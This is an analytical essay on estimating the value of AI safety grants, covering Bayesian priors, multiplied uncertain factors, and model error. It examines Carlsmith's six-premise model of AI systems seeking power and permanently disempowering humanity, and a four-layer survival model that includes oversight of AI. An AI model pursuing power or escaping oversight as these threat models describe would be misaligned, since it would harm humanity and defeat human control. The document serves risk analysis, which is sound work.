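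Kaas and Karnofsky agreed more than Kaas's title suggests. As Nick Beckstead pointed out in the comments, Karnofsky had never claimed that the adjustment rules out extinction-risk charities in general. Karnofsky opposed the argument that any chance of success, however small, is enough. Kaas also rejected that argument, and expected organisations to overrate their own effectiveness. The two still disagreed about how much prior probability to give very high returns.

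### A correction applied to AI safety

In *On Priors*, Dickens (2016) thought that donors disagree about causes largely because they demand different amounts of evidence. He proposed making that demand explicit with a model that starts from a prior and adjusts each estimate according to the strength of its evidence. His spreadsheet model used lognormal distributions for the prior and the estimates, and expressed the results as multiples of the direct benefit of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households.

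In the raw estimates, AI safety research looked about 100 times as good as campaigning for animals. After the correction, animal campaigning scored about 20,000 and AI safety about 10,000, because the AI safety estimate was far less certain. Dickens had to widen the prior to three orders of magnitude before AI safety came out ahead, and he considered that much too wide. AI safety also came out ahead if he cut his uncertainty about how much work the safety problem requires from 1.7 orders of magnitude to about one, so the ranking depended on his guess about how uncertain that estimate was.

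Dickens's scores were more sensitive to his priors than his ranking was. He had assumed that a typical project aimed at the far future achieves 100 times GiveDirectly's direct benefit, and a typical animal campaign ten times. When he set every prior to GiveDirectly's level, the score for animal campaigning fell to 240 and the score for AI safety fell 84-fold to 119, but their order stayed the same.

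These results are ten years old, and Dickens revised the inputs soon after publishing them. A third option, persuading AI researchers to care about animals, had ranked first only because of an arithmetic error of several orders of magnitude. A commenter complained that the model used the prior to discount some kinds of evidence but not others. Dickens accepted many of the commenter's objections to his inputs and divided one ratio by ten.

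### Where the prior and the error size come from

Chris Smith, who had been responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his two and a half years there, argued in 2019 that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic. They require a prior and an error size, which he said nobody can supply for speculative projects. He called the approach a *wrong-way reduction*, meaning that it replaces a hard problem with a harder one. To judge one grant, a donor must first work out how good such grants are in general and how wrong estimates of them tend to be.

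titotal admits much of this. An evaluator sees only estimates, in which real differences and errors are already mixed together. Controlled experiments could separate them, but where those exist the errors are small and the correction matters least. A badly chosen correction might even make the estimates worse. According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the optimizer's curse, for similar reasons.

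David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's GiveWell post, showed how much the result depends on the assumed spread of cost-effectiveness among charities. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat a parasitic disease, and supposed that only the best 5% of them do that well. If the middle 95% of these charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, a typical one spends about $4,500 per life saved. If they span only one, it spends about $260. Barry thought this explained much of the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate to effective charities.

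A funder can have two evaluators score the same grants to help estimate how much weight a score should get. If the evaluators' errors are equally large and independent, the correlation between their scores equals that weight. The correlation would be 0.8 for titotal's grounded interventions and 0.2 for the speculative ones. Shared beliefs about AI would raise the correlation without making the scores more accurate, so in practice it gives an upper limit on the weight. Thrasymachus (2014), in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, proposed a geometric method for working out how far to move an estimate towards the average, and claimed, with caveats, that it improves on guesswork.

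Refusing to correct an estimate doesn't avoid Smith's problem, because it is also a choice of prior. The formula gives an estimate its full weight only if the error is zero or the prior is infinitely wide. Under an infinitely wide prior, a grant a million times better than the benchmark is no more surprising than one that equals it. Gelman (2017) blames a flat, "noninformative" prior for exciting but wrong claims about a link between parents' beauty and the sex of their children. Using that prior meant ignoring a huge literature showing that sex ratios vary very little. He thinks a researcher who starts from a confident, favourable prior has to justify it like any other modelling choice.

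This reply is right about the raw estimate, but a donor who accepts it still needs a prior. Karnofsky relied on intuition for his. He thought his brain took in far more relevant experience than he could name and justify, and that formalising only the part he could name could make his answers less accurate. He conceded that people can also use gut feelings as an excuse to believe what they want.

A donor can also try several priors and see whether the decision changes. The invented grant was estimated to cost $250 per expected life saved, against $4,000 for bed nets, and the evaluator's range implies an error of about 0.6 orders of magnitude. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the estimate gets a weight of 0.4. If the prior also assumes that a typical AI safety grant is as good as bed nets, the corrected median is about $1,300 per life, and the donor should still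 choose the grant. A noisier estimate would bring the corrected cost closer to $4,000 but never above it, because a prior centred on bed nets can only move the estimate towards their cost.

But GiveWell picked its top charities from many candidates, so a typical AI safety grant might be a hundred times worse. The corrected median is then about $20,000 per life, which makes bed nets the better choice. Using the mean instead of the median lowers both costs per life by about a third and changes neither decision. The most useful thing for this donor to find out is how a typical AI safety grant compares with bed nets, which matters more than the exact width of the prior.

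### Discounting the same doubt twice

The formula assumes that the estimate doesn't yet take any prior into account, but few people estimate that way. If an evaluator considers a 20% fall in risk per doubling of safety work, then writes down 5% because 20% sounds too good to be true, they have already used a prior. Kaas warns that correcting such a figure again counts the prior twice. If the evaluator and the reader start from the same prior, and the evaluator has applied it fully, the reader should accept the figure without correcting it.

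Correcting an estimate twice causes the largest proportional error when the estimate is noisiest. With a weight of 0.8, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 160 instead of 200. With a weight of 0.2, as for a noisier estimate, it becomes 10 instead of 50.

Partial discounts are harder to handle. An evaluator may have allowed for wasteful management, for example, but not for the chance that the research fails. The reader then needs to correct only for the chance of failure. titotal makes a similar point about GiveWell's estimates for deworming, which already include a large discount because the main evidence comes from a single trial. Applying a full correction for the optimizer's curse as well would partly penalise the same lucky result again.

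Readers can avoid this only if they know which discounts an estimate already includes. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, commented on Karnofsky's post that his group informally moved estimates towards a prior when comparing charities, but published the raw figures. The group had no adjusted figures to publish at the time, and he expected people to dislike numbers that depended so heavily on someone else's prior. Raw figures let readers apply their own prior once, but anyone who takes them literally will expect too much.

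## What happens when uncertain factors are multiplied

How far to move an estimate towards a prior depends on how large its error is likely to be. Impact estimates multiply several guesses, so their error depends on how uncertain each guess is and whether the guesses tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Six uncertain factors

Suppose an estimate multiplies six lognormally distributed factors. Each factor's *90% interval*, the range with a 90% chance of containing the right value, spans a factor of ten. Multiplying the six low ends, and then the six high ends, gives a range that spans a factor of a million. That range is far too wide if the errors are independent, because the six factors will rarely all lie near the same end of their intervals.

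When independent factors are multiplied, the variances of their errors add on a logarithmic scale. Each of the six factors has an interval one order of magnitude wide, so the interval for the product is √6, or about 2.45, orders wide, which is a factor of about 280. The mean of each factor is about 1.28 times its median, so the mean of the product is a little over four times its median.

| Correlation between the errors (in logarithms) | Span of the product's 90% interval | Mean divided by median |
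|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 38,000 | 170 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 6,800 |

The median is the same in all three rows. In the last row, the mean is higher than 98% of the possible values, so the expected value comes almost entirely from a small chance that all six factors are very high together.

People who multiply six best guesses often don't say whether the guesses are means or medians. With these distributions, multiplying medians gives the median of the product, which is too low as an expected value by the ratio in the last column. Multiplying means gives the right expected value only in the first row. For two factors X and Y, the rule is:

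mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The *covariance* of two factors is positive if they tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. The product of the six means is 4.3 times the median whatever the correlation, so with perfect correlation it is about 1,550 times lower than the true mean of the product.

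Because variances add, the most uncertain factor matters far more than the others. If one factor's interval spans a 100-fold range and the other five each span a tenfold range, the product's interval spans a 1,000-fold range. Knowing one of the narrower factors exactly would reduce that to about 670-fold, while narrowing the widest factor to a tenfold range would reduce it to about 280-fold.

### Why probabilities behave differently

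A lognormal factor can be arbitrarily large, but several factors in AI estimates are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. A probability estimated at 50% could be a hundred times too high but at most two times too low. A high probability also can't make up for a low one. Four probabilities of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and including a sixth probability of 100% leaves the product unchanged.

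If six independent probabilities are each equally likely to be 10% or 70%, each has a mean of 40%, but their product has a mean of 0.4% and a median of only 0.03%. If all six are instead high or low together, the mean of the product is 5.9%, about 14 times as high. Correlation can't raise that mean above 40% in this example, because a product of probabilities is never larger than any one of them.

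### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known calculation of this kind for AI. The paper estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems it no longer controls. It counts this loss as an *existential catastrophe* if it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. Each probability below assumes that all earlier premises are true.

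| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
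| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to about 5%. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but the note gave no new figures for the premises.

Conditioning each premise on the earlier ones accounts for dependence between the events, but not for errors that several of the probabilities share. If Carlsmith overrates the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, for example, his third, fourth and fifth figures are probably all too high. When he entered low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Sampling from distributions narrowed the range somewhat, but he noted that this missed some of the correlations. His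 central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into stages and multiplying modest probabilities. He calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The product rule is correct, so his objection is to the probabilities that people put into it.

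One source of error is failing to condition fully on the earlier premises. To estimate the probability of total disempowerment, his fifth premise, Carlsmith had to imagine a world where AI systems have already done over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, even though he expected earlier warnings and strong incentives to prevent it. A society that let this happen is probably worse than average at controlling AI. An estimator who doesn't fully account for that will set the probability too low. Raising both of Carlsmith's 40% figures to 60% would more than double his result, to 11.6%.

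Many people also hesitate to give a probability near 100%. If six stages each deserve 99%, the product is 94%, but an estimator who gives each one 90% gets 53%. With ten stages, the product should be 90%, but the estimator gets 35%. Adding nearly certain steps to an argument can therefore greatly lower the estimated probability of its conclusion.

Finally, the outcome may come about even if some of the premises are false. For instance, developers might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted that this made his product a lower bound, and suggested adding a percentage point or two. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced his report, he also wrote that he didn't think such cases made up more than about half the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%,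 well above his adjusted figure.

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, objected that dividing the risk into steps that must all occur may be less natural than treating it as *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's framing might push estimates down. Carlsmith asks how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

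Someone who gives middling probabilities to everything can get very different risk estimates depending on how the argument is framed. If a catastrophe needs six steps and each gets 60%, the risk is about 5%, but if safety needs six such steps, the risk is about 95%. Carlsmith tried to check for this by restating his argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and by reducing it to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Both versions gave a risk of about 5%. But he had already spent a long time with the six-premise version and had tried to make his answers consistent, so he didn't think the exercise removed much bias.

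### Errors in the other direction

Someone who directly estimates a 30% chance of an AI takeover may not have considered the conditions it depends on, such as whether anyone will build suitable systems by the date in question and whether people will fail to correct early failures. Carlsmith thought that refusing to divide a claim into parts risked this mistake. A forecaster who commented on his draft said that good forecasters often break questions down, though he remembered using at most four steps himself. The forecaster thought this helped because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war after a minor clash.

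*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. If an estimator lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds them up, the total can be far too high. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 4%, and the estimator gives each 8%. The estimates add up to 80%, but the true chance that at least one route leads to the outcome is 34%. Part of the excess comes from doubling each probability, and part from adding them, which counts a case more than once if several routes succeed.

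Whether a multiplied estimate is too low depends largely on whether every step is necessary. Carlsmith argued that nearly any catastrophe of the kind he had in mind would involve his last three premises, and that his first was a fairly weak condition. If such a catastrophe happened even though one of his premises was false, that premise would therefore most likely be the one about strong incentives or the one about the difficulty of building safe systems. Even if every step is necessary, the conditional probabilities can be too low, and Carlsmith's appendix can't rule that out.

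### Resampling a survey

Alex Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that most people had overlooked the effect of uncertainty about each step. He entered the paper in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% if advanced AI is built. Bates asked readers of online communities interested in AI risk to estimate six probabilities modelled on Carlsmith's, without the 2070 deadline and assuming that somebody builds advanced AI. He received 42 responses.

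Multiplying respondents' average answers for each stage gave a risk of 18.7%, while their direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 who called themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Estimating in stages lowered the answer by about a fifth to a quarter. This fits the multiple-stage charge, but critics who make that charge against Carlsmith would need a much larger effect to explain their disagreement with him. The comparison is also weak evidence, because the same people gave both answers in one survey and may have made them agree.

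Bates then produced 5,000 simulated estimates. For each one, he picked a respondent's answer at random for each question separately, then multiplied the answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at or above 50%. He gave 1.6% as the central figure and concluded that the risk is probably below 3%.

He got 1.6% by taking the *geometric mean of the odds*, which means converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms, and converting the result back to a probability. Very low results pull this average down much more than they pull down the ordinary, or *arithmetic*, mean. For a 0.01% risk and a 50% risk, the arithmetic mean is 25% and the geometric mean of the odds is about 1%. The arithmetic mean for Bates's simulations was about 9.6%.

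When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean of the products was about 17.3%. Randomly mixing answers from different people reduced it to 9.6%, although missing answers may account for some of the difference. Changing the type of average then reduced it to 1.6%.

In an example from the comments, Aida gives every stage 10%, so her overall risk is one in a million. Bjorn gives every stage 99%, so his is 94%. If each is equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. Drawing each stage at random from Aida or Bjorn reduces the arithmetic mean to 2.6%, because most draws mix her low estimates with his high ones. But their answers probably differ so consistently because they have different views of AI, so evidence that Bjorn was wrong about one stage would be a reason to trust him less about the others.

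Bates agreed that this was the strongest objection to his method. He found some correlation between respondents' answers to different questions, mostly involving the question about how hard it is to make AI safe, but thought it too weak to overturn his conclusion. The correlation does matter for an expected value, because keeping each person's answers together nearly doubled the arithmetic mean.

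### Which average a decision needs

If 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe. Anyone whose beliefs match Bates's distribution must therefore put the overall probability at the arithmetic mean, 9.6%, rather than at 1.6%.

A commenter used a bet to show how the wrong average can lead to a bad decision. A player wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, for an average of 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only about 9%, so a player who used it would turn down a good bet.

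Geometric averaging can still be useful for combining different people's forecasts of the same event. Its defenders cite two large tests in which it did better than the arithmetic mean. A funder could therefore use it to pool several opinions about one stage. But once the funder has settled on a distribution and needs the chance of catastrophe, the arithmetic mean is the right one.

The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations if there should be many. The average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a large chance that there are none. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none. If a coin toss decided between a 3% and a 33% risk of catastrophe, however, the average of the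 two, 18%, would be the overall chance of catastrophe.

Bates replied that either average was defensible and that a single summary mattered less than the distribution. He compared AI risk to buying a house in an area where a bad electrician called Smith wired some of the homes. A house wired by Smith has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. The owner of a dangerous house should rewire or sell it, while the owner of a safe one can save money on insurance. Finding out who did the wiring is therefore more useful than knowing the average risk. He recommended that funders do more to learn whether AI risk is high or low, especially by studying whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power.

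This is good advice for a funder who can investigate before acting. But if Smith wired 18% of the houses, an owner who must insure today without knowing who wired the house faces a 10% risk of fire, even though most houses have a risk of only 1%. The word "world" also makes the survey result sound more factual than it is. The simulations show how much 42 people disagree, and there may be no discoverable fact, comparable to who wired a house, that corresponds to each simulated estimate.

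### From risk to risk reduction

The distribution matters more when a donor wants to know how much a grant would reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The average is 50%, but extra safety work may achieve little in either case, because AI is nearly safe already or nearly impossible to make safe. If the risk is instead known to be close to 50%, the same work may achieve much more. A donor who uses only the average would treat these two situations as equal.

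An estimate of a grant's impact combines uncertainty about the risk with uncertainty about the grant's effect on it. If a grant lowered Carlsmith's fifth probability from 40% to 39%, it would reduce his total risk by about 13 basis points. That figure is one percentage point multiplied by the other five probabilities, so if their product were twice as large, the estimated impact would be too.

Tractability, the grant's share of total effort and the chance that the work would not happen without the grant all add uncertainty, and they may depend on how serious the risk is. The table shows the invented $1 million grant again, now with two equally likely cases whose inputs average to the original values.

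| Factor | Risk is low | Risk is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe without safety work | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Share of that risk the whole field can remove | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| The grant's share of the field's work | 0.015% | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| Chance that the work would not have happened anyway | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Risk removed, in basis points | 0.0034 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |

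Multiplying the averages gives 0.005 basis points, as before. The correct expected value is 0.0022 basis points, less than half as much, because the other factors are lower when the risk is higher. In the high-risk case, the problem is harder to solve, and the obvious danger has attracted other funders, so each grant is a smaller part of the effort and easier to replace. The grant removes about three times as much risk in the low-risk case as in the high-risk case. With the correct expected value, the estimated cost per expected life saved rises from $250 to about $560.

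The correlations could also go the other way. Perhaps the risk is high because few people work on it, which would also leave cheap improvements undone and few other funders willing to pay for them. Swapping the values of the last three inputs between columns keeps their averages the same but raises the expected value to 0.015 basis points, about seven times the figure in the table. An evaluator can account for such correlations by multiplying the factors within each case and then averaging the results.

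## When the model itself may be wrong

An evaluator can correctly multiply the factors within each case and average the results, and still get the wrong answer, because the formula may leave out something that matters. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how large this problem can be, using the example of physicists' assurances that particle colliders will not destroy the Earth.

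### The flawed-argument formula

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Anyone deciding whether to run a collider also has to count the cases where the reasoning fails. If X is the disaster and the vertical bar means "given that", then:

P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and only a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility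 of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues thought one in a thousand was a rather optimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals receive. An argument can also fail without giving a journal grounds for retraction. They also cite audits that found errors in around 88% of working spreadsheets.

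The model can also be wrong when the arithmetic is right. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. They understood the physics and knew that the stakes were high. Sometimes the background theory is wrong instead. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was warming it. The chance that an argument is sound is therefore the chance that its theory, model and arithmetic are all good enough.

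One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the wider safety case. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. But after correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and the probability of disaster given a flaw may be tiny. Ord and colleagues consider that probability the hardest term to estimate.

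Their own argument might also be flawed. They reply that even someone who is 90% sure it is flawed should raise a risk estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### From risks to benefits

The formula changes moderate estimates much less. If there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's six premises are the wrong way to divide up the problem, and the risk in that case is 20%, his 5% estimate becomes 9.5%. If the risk in that case is 1%, his estimate becomes 3.8%.

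The benefit of a single grant is a tiny number even when the risk is not, so it is more exposed. The same formula applies, with expected benefits in place of the probabilities of disaster:

expected benefit = (benefit if sound) × P(sound) + (benefit if flawed) × P(flawed)

The invented $1 million grant removes an estimated 0.005 basis points of risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the grant actually adds a full basis point, perhaps by provoking a political backlash. The expected effect is then about −0.005 basis points, a net increase in risk about as large as the estimated reduction. If the grant instead removes a full basis point in that 1% of cases, the expected benefit is about three times the original estimate. An effect 200 times the estimate seems unlikely for a small research group, though less so for a political campaign.

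If the model is wrong, the evaluator has to rely on whatever seemed likely before anyone built it. The formula is therefore another way of using a prior. Kaas's simple model, in which an estimate is either exactly right or worthless, is the special case where the formula's term for a wrong model is zero.

### A race instead of a chain

Bates, who resampled the survey answers, also tested the structure of Carlsmith's model. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six steps without modeling when they would happen. Bates instead modeled a race between an out-of-control AI catastrophe, an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war, and a complete solution to AI safety, in which whichever came first decided the outcome. He took most of the dates from a survey he had run in 2022 and simulated the race thousands of times, holding the probabilities of the steps at their averages so that only the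 structure would differ. The chance of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060, so in a model that uses only the median dates, the solution always comes too late. About a fifth of the responses put the solution first, and the simulation included those cases. However, part of the fall doesn't reflect greater safety, because in some runs another disaster happened sooner. Bates also assumed that the solution would come all at once, remove the risk entirely and depend on time rather than money or expertise. He acknowledged that these assumptions might be wrong.

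A fall of a third is small by the standards of this field, but the new structure changes the estimated value of particular grants more. To credit work that delays dangerous AI by a year, an evaluator using Carlsmith's chain has to guess how it affects one of the six probabilities. In Bates's race model, a one-year delay raises the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, though he had little confidence in that figure.

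### Four layers of protection

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) models survival instead of catastrophe. Humanity survives if any one of four layers of protection holds. Either scientific obstacles or a worldwide ban may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If both fail, powerful systems may have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity (*alignment*), or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (*oversight*). Each layer's chance of holding is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. If each chance is 50%, there is a 6.25% chance that all four fail.

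Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argued that even someone with no information shouldn't give oversight 50%. The best way to control powerful AI is probably with other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Grossi therefore divided oversight into a kind that needs aligned AI and a kind that doesn't, and treated them as equally likely. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so the chance of successful oversight falls to 25% and the chance of doom rises to 9.375%. Adding a third kind, which depends on a ban, brings the chance of doom to 10.4%. (Grossi calls the first increase roughly 33%, but it is 50%.)

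Grossi used the same formula throughout and changed only one of its probabilities. His 25% has no better basis than 50%, since it depends on how many kinds of oversight he chose to list. Still, the direction of the change seems right, and its effect is limited, because the chance of doom would be 12.5% even if oversight were useless without alignment.

Survival routes that nobody has listed would instead lower the estimated chance of doom. If the evaluator adds a fifth layer for "other survival stories" and gives it 50%, the estimate halves to 3.125%. If that layer is really four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the estimate falls to 0.39%. An evaluator who professes the same ignorance can therefore get anything from 0.39% to 10.4%, and Grossi concluded that there is no sensible basis for giving the extra layer a number or even a range.

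Replying to other critics in December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues accepted a fifth story, in which aligned AIs restrain misaligned ones. They also agreed with one critic, Leonard Dung, that their method gives an upper bound on the risk because it leaves out some stories, but doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. They compared it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, which usually include the real one. But people know from experience why friends miss parties, and they have no such experience with superhuman AI. The result is also an upper bound only if the estimates don't overstate how likely the listed layers are to protect us, which Grossi disputes.

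Grossi also warned that a campaign for a ban might cut off research funding and then fail, leaving people less able to oversee the powerful AI that arrives anyway. An evaluator who used the four layers to value a grant to that campaign would count the chance of a ban but leave out the harm from a failed attempt.

### Why a narrow interval can mislead

Evaluators often enter a range for each input and have a computer draw from those ranges thousands of times. The resulting interval reflects only the uncertainty in those inputs, so readers could not tell from it that the invented estimate lacks a term for adoption by AI companies.

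More runs don't correct an error in the model. The mean effect of the invented grant in the model is about 0.0133 basis points. The simulated mean would typically be within about 0.0003 of that with 10,000 runs, and within about 0.00003 with a million. But if the companies adopt one result in five, the correct mean is 0.0027. The million-run estimate is then five times too high, and its error is over 300 times the apparent margin of 0.00003.

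Extra decimal places can be just as misleading. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the chance of disaster would be about 10⁻²⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

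### How long the effects last

The estimate of $250 per life counts only people alive today. Including future generations makes preventing extinction look far more valuable, but only if the effect lasts. Tarsney (2023) examined this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on extinction risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney deliberately made this figure very low. He supposed that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and credited the grant with a share of that increase proportional to the labour it would fund.

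Persistence enters the model as a rate, r, the expected number of events per year that would cancel the difference the grant made. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, for example, or another intelligent species might have replaced humanity if it had died out. The chance that the difference lasts t years is e^(−rt), so r works like a discount rate. If humanity stays on Earth, the grant's value is roughly:

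value = p × v / r

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival and v is the value of civilisation per year, which Tarsney set at 6 billion years of healthy life. The grant beats the health programmes only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year. If humanity instead settles other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time, and the grant beats the health programmes if r is below about 1.35 in 10,000.

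With r at one in a million per year, the grant is worth about 1% as much as the health programmes if humanity stays on Earth, and 47 million times as much if humanity spreads into space. Tarsney left open which model is right. He asked how little probability a reasonable person could give to the assumptions that favour the grant, and used those minimum probabilities to calculate the grant's lowest expected value.

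| Assumptions favouring the grant | Minimum probability | Minimum expected value (health programmes = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity settles other stars | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 |
| It also faces at most one cancelling event per million years | 1 in 1 million | 47 |
| It settles other stars and runs vast numbers of happy simulated minds around each one | 1 in 1 billion | 1,100 |
| All of the above | 1 in 1 trillion | 160 billion |

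The least likely combination of assumptions contributes the most to Tarsney's estimate of the grant's expected value. He concluded that the case for the grant is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that it may depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. A reviewer suggested that some of the favourable assumptions might deserve probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make their contribution negligible. Tarsney thought probabilities that low were overconfident but admitted that the evidence doesn't clearly rule them out. He didn't give each input a full probability distribution because the result would then depend on the extreme ends, where there are no data.

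A donor who accepts the figures for the invented grant doesn't need these scenarios, because on those figures the grant's reduction in risk is 25 million times Tarsney's p. If the reduction lasted a thousand years, the grant would beat the health programmes even with humanity confined to Earth and r at 1% per year. For this donor, the main question is whether the estimated reduction in risk is anywhere near right.

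### What averaging over models can repair

An evaluator who has several plausible models can weight each by its probability and average the results. Weighting Bates's two structures equally gives a risk of about 8%. This is better than treating either one as certain, and an unlikely model can't distort an average of probabilities much, since a model with a 1% weight can add at most one percentage point. Tarsney averages the value of the future, which has no upper limit, so a scenario with a weight of one in a trillion can dominate the result.

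Averaging also helps less when all the models share a mistake. Ord and colleagues recommend using independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. Physicists did this when they assessed the danger of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Several theories imply that any such black holes would quickly evaporate. Even if those theories are wrong, white dwarfs and neutron stars have long survived constant cosmic ray strikes, which suggests that the black holes would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. AI risk has no comparable body of observations, and variants of Carlsmith's model reuse most of his premises.

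An evaluator can't give weight to a model structure that nobody has thought of, just as Kelvin couldn't have given any to radioactive heating. But the evaluator can set aside some probability for unknown flaws and ask how bad they would have to be to change the decision. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the invented grant remains a better choice than bed nets at $4,000 per life unless, in the flawed cases, it does more than eight times as much harm as the good it promised. With a 50% chance, harm a little less than the promised benefit in those cases would make bed nets the better choice.

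## How far published AI safety estimates move when their inputs change

Anyone with access to a published model can change one input and recalculate the answer. This shows which inputs the answer depends on and sometimes reveals mistakes, but it can't show that the answer is right.

### One career, priced in donations

Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, wanted to know how much good one more safety researcher would do. The estimate, published in April 2026, was that an early-career researcher does as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's top charities. Hazem chose inputs meant to be cautious, so that the result would be a floor. The core of the model is a product:

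lives saved = chance of catastrophe × share of that risk the career removes × chance that nobody equally good would take the job × people at stake

| Input | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Credited to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record |
| Fall in that risk per doubling of research | 5% | A comment on an earlier estimate |
| Research the career adds | 1.7 researcher-years, in a field total of 15,000 | 3.6 years of work before advanced AI arrives, marked down for inexperience |
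| Chance that nobody equally good would take the job | 30% | Judgment |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Everyone alive, plus half of the expected future births |

The 90 billion figure is based on 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. These inputs give about 165 billion future births, which Hazem halves because humanity might recover from an AI catastrophe.

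Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about one six-thousandth of a doubling, so the career removes about eight millionths of the risk. At $4,000 per life, Hazem values the whole career at $13.6 million. The model discounts GiveWell donations to 74% of face value, mainly because advanced AI might soon end poverty and save the same children anyway. Matching the career would therefore take $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million a year for 3.6 years.

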